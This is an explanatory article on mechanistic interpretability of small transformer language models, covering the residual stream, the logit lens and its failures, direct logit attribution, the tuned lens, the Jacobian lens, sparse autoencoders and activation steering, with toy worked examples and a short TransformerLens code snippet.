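# The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation steering on small language models

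## What a small language model computes and where the three methods look

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes the text through a stack of similar layers. Engineers choose the network's layout and its training data, but training sets the millions or billions of numerical weights without producing a description of what they compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work this out by examining the numbers a network produces between input and output.

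Newcomers to the field usually learn three methods first. The logit lens turns the model's intermediate internal state into a provisional prediction. A sparse autoencoder splits that state into a short list of candidate components, and activation steering alters it to see how the output changes. All three work on this internal state, called the residual stream, and run on models small enough for a laptop. What each method can show depends on what the residual stream contains and how the model turns it into a word.

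### From a sentence to a prediction

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. The smallest version, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers and is still the standard teaching example. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page, where most people download the model, lists 124 million parameters (the trained weights), a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum input of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI trained it only to guess the next token, using text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to.

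The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a notebook for TransformerLens, a widely used software library that exposes the internals of language models. It contains a convenient unfinished test sentence, "After John and Mary went to the store ...", which an English speaker would continue with "Mary".

A tokenizer, a fixed procedure that comes with the model, first cuts the sentence into 16 tokens, one for each word (with its leading space attached) and one for the comma. TransformerLens puts a special start marker in front, which makes 17. The tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1.

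Each token has a number that identifies its row in the embedding matrix, a table with 50,257 rows and 768 columns. The model adds to this row a second vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The result is one vector per position, and the rest of the computation consists of changing those vectors.

Each layer changes them in two steps. Write h for the vectors, and leave out a rescaling that comes before each step:

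h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both lines have the form h_next = h + f(h). The model computes an update and adds it to what was already there.

Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads in each layer, and each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every position up to and including t, divides by √64, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It averages the values with those weights, maps the average back to 768 numbers and adds it to the vector at position t. Because the head doesn't use later positions, information only flows forwards through the text. At the last position of the example, the starting vector encodes only the token " to" and its position,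 so any information about Mary there must have come through an attention head.

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention mostly routes information while MLPs often transform it or retrieve facts.

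Because every step only adds to the vector, its value at any layer is the starting embedding plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps so far. This running sum, which has 25 terms after 12 layers, is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Layers read from it and add to it, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The value of the residual stream for a given text, layer and position is an activation.

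After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Each logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's row, so the further the vector points along the row for " Mary", the higher the score for " Mary".

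GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. As a result, if you send the embedding of " her" straight to the unembedding, skipping the layers, the top three tokens are " her", " hers" and " herself", as Calvin University's course notebook *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* shows. The layers therefore have to turn a vector that resembles the current token into one that resembles the next.

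The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

In the test sentence, " Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. " the" is second, with 15.38 and 4.67%, and " John" is third, with 15.35 and 4.54%. The gap between the first two logits is 2.71, and e to the power 2.71 is about 15, which is also the ratio of their probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between logits. The notebook's settings shift the logits in this way, so running the sentence in a different library may give quite different logits but the same 70%.

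The model's preference between Mary and John depends on which of them is the giver. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* runs the sentence again with Mary as the giver, and " John" leads " Mary" by 4.28 logits, after trailing by 2.74 in the original sentence. In the first notebook, the right name led the wrong one by an average of 3.55 logits over eight prompts of the same pattern, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

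The model makes a prediction like this at every position, not just the last one. To write longer text, a program picks a token from the final distribution, appends it and runs the model again. The pick is usually partly random, and how random depends on a setting called temperature, which divides the logits before softmax. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows one prompt where raising the temperature lowers the leading candidate's probability from 73% to 22%.

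### Directions and superposition

There is little point in searching the 768 numbers in an activation for one that represents gender and another that represents tense, because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole residual stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically.

Researchers look for directions instead. A property is a direction if there is a fixed vector d such that the dot product d · h measures how strongly the property is present in the activation h, and adding a multiple of d to h changes the model's output as if the property had become stronger. Calvin University's notebook illustrates the idea with GPT-2's embedding matrix. It subtracts the vector for "he" from the vector for "she", adds the difference to "his", and finds that the token with the highest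 dot product is " her". The same calculation with "big", "biggest" and "small" gives " smallest". Both examples are hand-picked and use embeddings before any layer has run, so they are weak evidence for the idea.

The claim that models represent properties as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues count it among several assumptions of the field that nobody has rigorously proven. The evidence they list for it includes simple linear classifiers that succeed on many properties, steering along single directions, and sparse autoencoders. The evidence they list against it includes features that interact nonlinearly and features that spread over several dimensions, as days of the week might if they fit a circle better than a line. They settle on a weak version, in which the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings. Some of the supporting evidence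 is limited because it comes from methods that can only return directions. For example, a sparse autoencoder returns a list of directions whatever the model is doing, so its output alone cannot show that directions were the right thing to look for.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, which seems too few for all the properties that matter in predicting English text. It has room for vastly more directions that are *nearly* at right angles. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. The superposition hypothesis is that models have more features (properties the model itself represents) than dimensions, and represent them along nearly perpendicular directions. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a reading along another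 feature's direction picks up a faint false signal. Interference stays low if most features are absent most of the time, because they are then rarely active together.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows that a tiny network can store five features in two numbers. The network compresses artificial features x into h = Wx and is trained to rebuild them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. When the features were active all the time, the trained network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it kept all five, arranged in a regular pentagon. Neighbours in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature picks up about 31% of each neighbour's value. A negative b followed by the ReLU can filter much of that out.

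So superposition can occur in a neural network, but this doesn't establish that it occurs in GPT-2. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear what carries over to real networks. The usual evidence from language models is that single neurons in the MLPs respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues note that this can also happen in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that methods like the sparse autoencoder can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. Finding thousands of directions in GPT-2 small therefore doesn't establish how many features the model represents.

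### Decoding, decomposing and changing the stream

The logit lens decodes the residual stream by taking the vector from a middle layer and applying the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, skipping the layers in between. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, after noticing that GPT-2's middle layers often decode to sensible guesses at the next token. The method can work because each layer adds to the same running sum, so a vector from layer 6 at least has the right shape for the matrix that normally takes the output of layer 12. The lens shows only what scores over vocabulary tokens can express, and an activation may contain much more.

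A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained on a large collection of the model's activations. It approximates each activation as a sum, h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with thousands of directions d but only a few nonzero amounts z. Each unit of the autoencoder, with its amount and direction, is called a latent. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, lists one from layer 2 of GPT-2 small with the label 'names containing the word "Marie"'. A different language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote that label. The label is a guess about the latent, and the latent itself is only a candidate for a feature.

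Activation steering changes the stream while the model runs. A few lines of code replace h with h + αv at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α sets how much of it to add. The later layers then run as usual on the result. If v is the direction for a cheerful tone, for example, the text should become more cheerful as α grows, at least until αv outweighs everything else in the stream.

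The first two methods observe and the third intervenes. Lincroft and colleagues put the difference this way: observation shows what a model represents, and intervention shows what it uses. An activation can contain information that no later layer ever reads, and looking at the activation harder will not reveal this. You have to change something and rerun the model. (A sparse autoencoder can serve both purposes. Reading off its latents is observation, while setting one to zero and letting the model carry on is an intervention, a form of ablation.)

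A TransformerLens notebook shows what intervention adds. It uses two versions of a sentence that differ in a single token, the name of the giver. The notebook copies the residual stream from one run into the other, one layer and one position at a time, and records when the answer flips. In the early layers, only the copy at the giver's name has any effect. After attention heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) have run, the copy at the final " to" matters instead. So the model carries the relevant information at the name for more than half its depth, then moves it to the final " to", where it predicts the next word. Blunter interventions reveal less. When the same notebook zeroes the output of one attention head in the first layer, on a different sentence, the average loss rises from 4.00 to 5.45, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 1.8% to 0.4%. This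 shows that the head contributes to the model's predictions, but not what it computes.

### Which models count as small

There is no official cut-off. A workable one is about three billion parameters, since at two bytes each these take up 6 gigabytes and a single consumer machine can both run the model and store its activations. The models that turn up most often in tutorials and small experiments are these:

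| Family | Developer | Sizes under the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | 124M, 355M, 774M, 1.5B |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 14M to 2.8B, in eight steps |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google | 2.6B |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270M, 1B |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 0.6B, 1.7B |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Meta | 1.2B |

Both TransformerLens notebooks list GPT-2 small at 80 million parameters, while Calvin University counts 124,439,808. The lower figure most likely excludes the embeddings, since the embedding matrix has 50,257 × 768, or about 39 million, parameters, and removing it and the position vectors leaves about 85 million.

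Learners use these models mainly because they are quick. Neel Nanda, who wrote the TransformerLens library, argues on its front page that much of the appeal is seeing results soon after having an idea, and that a small model in a free online notebook is enough for many open problems. Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their teaching website because it is well known, runs fast enough in a browser, and shares its basic architecture with later models. The online lesson *The logit lens* runs the method in the browser on a newer model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Learners can also use larger models on remote servers. Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy students try the logit lens on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way.

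The newer families differ from GPT-2 in ways that can break code written for it. Llama 3 models let several attention heads share keys and values, and their MLPs have an extra gating step. Pythia computes attention and MLP in parallel instead of one after the other, and it has separate embedding and unembedding matrices. All of them keep the running sum, so the same three methods apply to each.

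## How to read intermediate predictions with the logit lens

The logit lens applies a model's last step, from residual stream to next-token probabilities, at every layer and position. For an activation h, the calculation is

p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's own final normalisation, including its learned scale and shift. The method adds no parameters and needs no training.

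### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and store the residual stream after each layer. For the 17-token sentence about John and Mary, GPT-2 small yields 12 × 17 = 204 vectors.
2. Apply the final normalisation to each vector.
3. Multiply each result by the unembedding matrix, which gives 50,257 logits per vector.
4. Apply softmax to turn the logits into probabilities.
5. Draw a grid with layers along one side and positions along the other, and write the most probable token in each cell.

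In TransformerLens, these lines print the top token at the last position, layer by layer:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
for layer in range(model.cfg.n_layers):
    h = cache["resid_post", layer]
    probs = model.unembed(model.ln_final(h)).softmax(dim=-1)
    print(layer, model.to_str_tokens(probs[0, -1].argmax()))
```

At the last layer, the lens must reproduce the model's real output, so comparing the two tests the code. If they differ, the normalisation is the first thing to check. Hugging Face's library returns GPT-2's last stored vector with the final normalisation already applied, so code that applies it again gets the last layer wrong. The formulas in Barez and colleagues' survey and in *Week 1*, a Northeastern University course page, have the opposite error and omit the normalisation. A vector that is too long or too short makes the probabilities too sharp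 or too flat, and omitting the learned scale and shift can also change which token ranks first.

Storage becomes a problem with longer texts. A full 1,024-token input to GPT-2 small produces about 620 million probabilities across its 12 layers, or 2.5 gigabytes at four bytes each. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) describes a method that reduces storage by keeping only the 256 most probable tokens at each layer.

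Northeastern's page illustrates one column of such a grid with the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". From early layers to late, the top tokens at the last position are "thing", "jazz", "horn", "horn" and "trumpet". Each of the other columns shows predictions of what follows a different token in the prompt. The predictions in the "Miles" column, for instance, are made without access to the rest of the sentence. This confused some of the philosophy students Lincroft and colleagues taught, since a chatbot appears to predict only at the end. In the same workshop, the lens worked best on prompts whose answer is a single predictable token. A longer answer has no row of its own in the unembedding matrix, so the lens can show only its individual tokens.

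### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a residual stream of two numbers. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (2, 0) for "Paris", (0, 2) for "Rome" and (1, 1) for "the". The state is (0.6, 0.8) at a middle layer and (1, 0) at the final layer. Both states have length 1, so we assume that normalisation does not change them.

Each logit is a dot product. For "Rome" at the middle layer it is 0 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.

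| Token | Middle logit | Middle probability | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1.2 | 27% | 2 | 67% |
| Rome | 1.6 | 40% | 0 | 9% |
| the | 1.4 | 33% | 1 | 24% |

The grid would show "Rome" and then "Paris". Without normalisation, a final state of (0.5, 0) would give "Paris" 51% instead of 67%.

### Top token, rank and KL divergence

A real layer has 50,257 probabilities per position, and there are three common ways to condense them.

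The top token is the simplest summary of a layer's prediction, but it doesn't show how close the next token was. In the middle layer of the toy model, "Rome" has a probability of 40% and "the" has 33%. A small change to the state could swap them, and the grid would then show a different top token even though the probabilities had barely changed.

You can also follow one token, usually the model's final answer, and record its rank at each layer. "Paris" is third at the middle layer and first at the end. In a real model, the ranks can show that the eventual answer was already in the top ten while the cell showed another word. However, rank does not show how probable a token is. In an example from *LLM Microscope* (2025), a token with a probability of 1% might rank first after "The", where almost anything can follow, but far down the list after "Harriet Tub". Ranks in early layers also favour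 common words, and a token's rank can cross a threshold more than once. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) record the earliest layer at which the answer reaches a given rank, then repeat the analysis with the last crossing to check that the pattern holds.

Which token you follow also matters. The rank of the model's own final answer measures convergence, but the rank of the correct answer does so only when the model is right.

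The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution at a layer with the final one:

KL(final ‖ layer) = Σ_i p_final(i) × log(p_final(i) / p_layer(i))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For the toy model it is 0.39, using natural logarithms. That number doesn't show that "Paris" and "Rome" changed places, because a layer can also have a substantial divergence when its top prediction matches the final one but its confidence differs. For example, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, tested models from GPT-2 small up to 14 billion parameters on family puzzles such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". They found that in almost all the models, the last layers spread the probability out again after an earlier layer had concentrated it.

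Curth and colleagues also used a readout suited to questions with a fixed set of answers. They compared only the 14 family words in their puzzles, such as "daughter" and "uncle", and took the highest-scoring one. This excludes irrelevant words, but some family word always scores highest, even at a layer that decodes to nonsense. The top family word means little when the total probability of all 14 is low, so they tracked that total too. It became high about two-thirds of the way through each model.

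### What the first lens plots showed

The first logit lens plots, in nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*, came from the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The main test passage was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. A commenter later pointed to a paper that had applied essentially the same technique to BERT a few months before the post.

The earliest layers often decoded to nonsense. Later layers gave shallow predictions, often with the right part of speech, and then better ones, although some positions skipped a stage. After "an aut", the top prediction was first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma and never became the correct "billion". At most positions, the final answer was already near the top by the middle layers, and the remaining layers mainly reordered the leading candidates.

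These plots came from a few passages in one model, but later work supports the general trend. Gupta and colleagues used a trained version of the lens on four models and found that roughly 60–80% of the early top tokens had changed by the final layer, so an early top token is a poor predictor of the model's final answer.

nostalgebraist was more surprised by what happened to the input. Before any layer has run, the lens decodes each position to the token already there, since GPT-2 embeds and unembeds with the same matrix. One might expect that token to fade gradually as the prediction takes over. Instead it vanished from the top of the list after the first layer, and measured by KL divergence, that layer's output already looked more like the final prediction than like the input. nostalgebraist concluded that GPT-2 converts its input into a guess at once and doesn't "keep the inputs around".

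A commenter called Gurkenglas objected that KL divergence isn't a distance. It isn't symmetric, and swapping the two layers in the toy example changes it from 0.39 to 0.45. It also doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so a series of divergences from the final layer can't be read as a path with one big jump and many small steps. It grows very large when the layer gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the final distribution. This happens at nearly every position for the raw input, because it puts almost all its probability on the current token.

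nostalgebraist also measured how far each layer was from the input and added the results to the post. There was still a jump after the first layer, but it was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, which is fairly high. This weakens the original claim considerably. The first layer removes the input from the top of the list, but some trace of it remains in the scores, and more may remain in directions to which the unembedding matrix gives little weight.

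Another test text gives one meaning of the word "plasma" in its first sentence, then repeats the phrase "when people say plasma" in its second and ends there. nostalgebraist found that GPT-2 correctly predicted the final "plasma" from the position just before it, but the word ranked poorly there until the very last layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, and in the revised plots that first occurrence kept an unusually good rank at its own position. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" were not well preserved in the other passage, even though "GPT" was appearing there for the first time.

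### Why middle layers decode at all

The transformer architecture doesn't guarantee that the logit lens will produce readable predictions from middle layers. One could build a model that gives exactly the same answers as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer and undoes the rotation at the end. The lens would return gibberish for this model's middle layers, even though they would contain the same information as GPT-2's.

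nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't end up like this. The first is the residual connection. Because every layer computes h + f(h), leaving the vector alone is easy and rotating the whole space takes work, so the same directions tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. The second is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. As a rough illustration, one change of size 10 costs 100, while ten changes of size 1 cost only 10 in total. Training therefore favours many small steps over one large one.

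*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports measurements that fit this account. It compares each layer's update with the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. At every layer, the update pointed at least slightly away from the gradient 95% of the time or more, so the layers tend to make gradual improvements. But gradual improvement doesn't require the vectors to be readable with the final matrix, and in a few models, including BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M, they often aren't.

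### Direct logit attribution

The logit lens decodes everything that has accumulated up to a layer, while direct logit attribution measures what a single layer or attention head contributed. Both use the same running sum. If the final vector is a sum of contributions, each logit is also a sum of contributions.

In the toy model, suppose a single layer changed the state from (0.6, 0.8) to (1, 0). The layer's output was the difference, (0.4, −0.8). Its dot product with "Paris" is 0.8 and with "Rome" −1.6, so the layer raised the score of "Paris" by 0.8 and lowered that of "Rome" by 1.6, which agrees with the table. The most useful figure is the change in the gap between the two scores, here 2.4, because the probabilities depend only on differences between scores.

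In real models, the final normalisation complicates this slightly because it divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. The standard remedy is to take that number from the complete run and use it for every contribution, so that they still add up. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that normalises each contribution separately. This breaks the sum and inflates small contributions, since a layer that added almost nothing is stretched to the same size as one that added a lot.

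Attribution gives clear results for GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary. In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) ran 1,000 such prompts. GPT-2 predicted the right name 94.8% of the time, by an average of 2.94 logits, and layer 9 made the largest contribution, at 2.74. Their formula also normalises parts separately, so 2.74 is better for ranking layers than as a share of 2.94. They then tested DistilGPT-2, a six-layer model trained to imitate GPT-2. It predicted the right name only 35.2% of the time, and no layer contributed more than 0.02.

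Contributions can also be negative. In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025), layers 10 and 11 reduce the lead of the right answer, and much of the reduction comes from head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11. Faumi and Sumanathilaka list the same two heads as working against the right name in GPT-2. If a lens curve peaks before the end and then dips, the cause may therefore be particular heads that reduce the right answer's lead. Attribution can identify those heads, but the lens can't.

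A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier positions, so one can also calculate how much each earlier token added to the final logit through that head, as *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains.

Direct attribution leaves out a component's effects through later components. A head in layer 9 may use the output of a head in layer 3, but attribution will credit only the head in layer 9. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures this bias in one model. The later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, and removing the 16 top-ranked from the earlier half changed 29%, so the two halves mattered about equally.

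### What a cell means

A cell in the grid gives the prediction that would result if no later layer added anything. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, and Curth and colleagues express the same definition in algebra by setting all later contributions to zero. The model never runs this way. Training evaluates only the final output, so a middle layer's vector doesn't have to give a meaningful prediction when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.

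So it is misleading to describe the grid as what the model believes at each step, although nostalgebraist and van Duijn and colleagues both use the word. Later layers may overwrite a "Rome" that appears in a cell, or never use it. The model may also use "Rome" when the cell doesn't show it, in a form that the lens can't decode, as GPT-2 presumably did with "plasma".

The layer at which an answer becomes readable may not be the layer that computed it. van Duijn and colleagues suggest that if "Paris" jumps from 100th place to first at layer 14, the attention heads or MLP in that layer probably retrieved the fact. That is possible, but layer 14 may equally have converted a result from layer 8 into a direction that the unembedding matrix can read. Curth and colleagues provide some evidence that the two layers can differ. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family puzzles in two ways,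 and both versions learned the task. When training could change all the weights, the family words became readable much earlier, particularly in the larger models. When training could change only the attention weights, the words appeared at about the same depth as before.

Different mechanisms can produce the same logit lens grid, so a grid alone doesn't explain what a model is doing. In a well-known example, Wendler and colleagues (2024) had multilingual models translate French into Chinese, and the middle layers decoded to English. The models may translate by way of English, but Northeastern's course page gives two other possible explanations for the same grid. The unembedding matrix, trained mostly on English, may turn almost any vector into English words, or the pattern may come from the way the tokenizer splits text.

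Only an intervention can show whether lens readings reflect the model's computation. Gupta and colleagues' readings from Pythia-6.9B suggested that on multiple-choice questions the model first gathers the valid options (A, B, C and D) and only later picks one. To test this, the researchers took the activation from a sentiment question, whose valid answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they inserted it at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it later. The switch came at about the layer suggested by the lens readings, so in this case the readings did match something the model was doing.

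## When the logit lens misreads a layer, and the lenses that correct for it

The logit lens decodes a middle layer with the unembedding matrix, which the model normally applies to the last layer's output. This works if both layers represent the same information in the same directions. If they don't, the lens still returns a full set of probabilities that looks normal.

The toy model with three tokens shows how far off the lens's readings can be. Its final state, (1, 0), gives "Paris" 67%, "the" 24% and "Rome" 9%. Suppose an earlier layer holds the same state rotated by 90 degrees, (0, 1), and later layers rotate it back. Applied to the earlier layer, the lens gives "Rome" 67% and "Paris" 9%, even though that layer contains everything the model needs to answer "Paris". Multiplying (0, 1) by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) undoes the rotation and produces (1, 0), for which the lens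 again gives "Paris" 67%.

Two newer methods apply a correcting matrix of this kind before the unembedding matrix. The tuned lens learns the matrix from examples, and the Jacobian lens computes it from the derivatives of the model's later layers.

### Models on which the plain lens fails

nostalgebraist found in 2021 that the logit lens got little out of GPT-Neo, an early open family of models in the style of GPT-3. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the 2023 paper by Nora Belrose and colleagues, added BLOOM and OPT 125M to the list.

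The failures look different across models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the grid shows no interpretable predictions before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers is often the input token, so much of the grid repeats the text.

In a third kind of failure, the lens gives some tokens too much probability at nearly every position, so they show up whatever the text is about. A single grid doesn't reveal this bias. Belrose and colleagues measured it by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and comparing them with the model's final probabilities, averaged over the same text. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. On the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different ability, differ by 0.0068 bits.

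Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. One is that the logit lens treats the contributions of all later layers as zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector to every activation, the model can come to rely on it, but the lens leaves it out. The other is that the directions in which activations vary drift from layer to layer, so they differ more between layers that are further apart. A few coordinates with enormous variance make this worse, and they can appear suddenly. In Pythia 12B, two appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from then on. One huge coordinate can shrink all the others when the final normalisation is applied.

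nostalgebraist's own remedy for GPT-Neo was to run the last layer on the middle activation before decoding it, which helped only partly.

Differences between model families also affect techniques built on the lens. DoLa, for example, contrasts token probabilities across layers to favour factual answers. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested it on models that earlier work had not covered and found that these models don't share the layer pattern DoLa needs.

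### The tuned lens

The tuned lens gives each layer its own matrix A and vector b:

p = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

In the rotated toy model, A would be the matrix that undoes the rotation, and b would be zero. For GPT-2 small, A and b together have about 590,000 numbers per layer, while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 39 million. Belrose and colleagues found that such a matrix took longer to train and often ended up worse.

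To train the lens, you run the model on ordinary text and adjust A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final probabilities. Belrose and colleagues chose this target over the actual next word so that training would not reward the lens for learning information the model hasn't learned. They started with A as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

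The trained lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens on every model family tested, and it removed most of the bias. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked almost as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B.

A lens could make better predictions while using different information from the model. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most. They then removed those directions from the model's activations and ran the later layers. The directions with the largest effect on the lens's output tended to have a disproportionately large effect on the model's output too.

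That is good evidence that A doesn't rely on something the model ignores, but it does little to rule out that the trained map adds information the layer doesn't yet contain. In the toy model, setting A to zero and b to (1, 0) makes the lens output "Paris" for every state. If the model usually answers "Paris", this useless lens will score well. Training the lens to match the final output rewards this kind of shortcut.

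Something close to it happens in practice. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's large models. In the first third of the layers, A was effectively the identity, and the entire advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input. In later layers, the lens tended to show the answer too early. For example, the model answers "red" to one prompt by way of "Mars". On a scale where the last layer is 100, the tuned lens ranked "red" first, ahead of "Mars", from layer 38 onwards. An early "red" therefore means that a trained map can guess the answer from that layer, not that the model has worked it out by then.

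The choice of lens matters more for some questions than for others. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how open and closed models respond to parts of a prompt. It repeated its logit lens analysis with tuned lenses on 100 held-out prompts and found little sign that the choice of lens affected the results.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in the same paper in July 2026. They calculate how the later layers respond to small changes instead of training a matrix to imitate the output.

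Add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and let the model carry on. The final residual stream at position t′, which is either t or some later position, shifts by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The part in brackets is called a Jacobian. For GPT-2 small it is a table of 768 × 768 numbers, and the number in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the final vector changes with coordinate j of the middle one. The Jacobian is different for every text and every pair of positions, so the method averages them:

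J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. The readout then has the familiar form:

p = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In the rotated toy model, the later layers turn every state back by 90 degrees, so their Jacobian is that rotation and the lens correctly outputs "Paris". If the later layers also added a constant vector, their Jacobian would not change, so the Jacobian lens has no fitted constant like b.

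The average includes later positions because models often retrieve information before they need it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" while processing "Jordan", where "basketball" would be a strange next word. The reviewer points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens in the Anthropic paper's tests, so most of the measured gain comes from including later positions.

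### What averaging keeps and loses

An average of many Jacobians may not behave like any one of them. Suppose the toy model's later layers rotate the state 90 degrees to the left in half of all texts and 90 degrees to the right in the other half. The two rotation matrices average to zero, so the lens would show no effect, even though the state has a strong effect in every text.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. A direction survives well if changes along it have a large effect on the final layer, and that effect stays steady over the following tokens and is similar in different texts. The topic of a document would qualify, but a word's grammatical type mostly would not, because it changes from one token to the next. Measurements on four open models agreed with the theory. The theory also implies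 that a direction that ranks high in the Jacobian lens can account for almost none of the variation in the activations or for a great deal of it.

Researchers disagree about how much the Jacobian differs from a trained map. The review argues that regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept, while a derivative measures only what a tiny increase in the concept would do. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that if a layer's activations followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian would be identical to the best least-squares map from that layer to the average of the present and future final states, so the review's distinction would not apply to this regression. Ostrow and colleagues reply that real activations are far from Gaussian because of those huge coordinates. Yan and colleagues' measurements on Qwen3-8B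 support this objection for early layers, where the gap between the Jacobian and the regression map was largest. The tuned lens also has a different target, the next-token distribution at the present position, so it would differ from the Jacobian lens even if activations were Gaussian.

Both groups' results suggest that other ways of averaging can work better than a plain average over everything. Yan and colleagues got better readings by averaging only the 10–20% of positions with the strongest effects. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each cluster.

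### The tests on Claude

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to compute a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, such as "Mars" above. They counted how often each lens ranked that concept near the top in at least one layer. On Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens beat the other two on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and passages that hint at an unnamed idea, and substantial on the other four sets, which covered translation, arithmetic, rhyme and misspelt words. The tuned lens came last and found almost none of the concepts in two of the sets.

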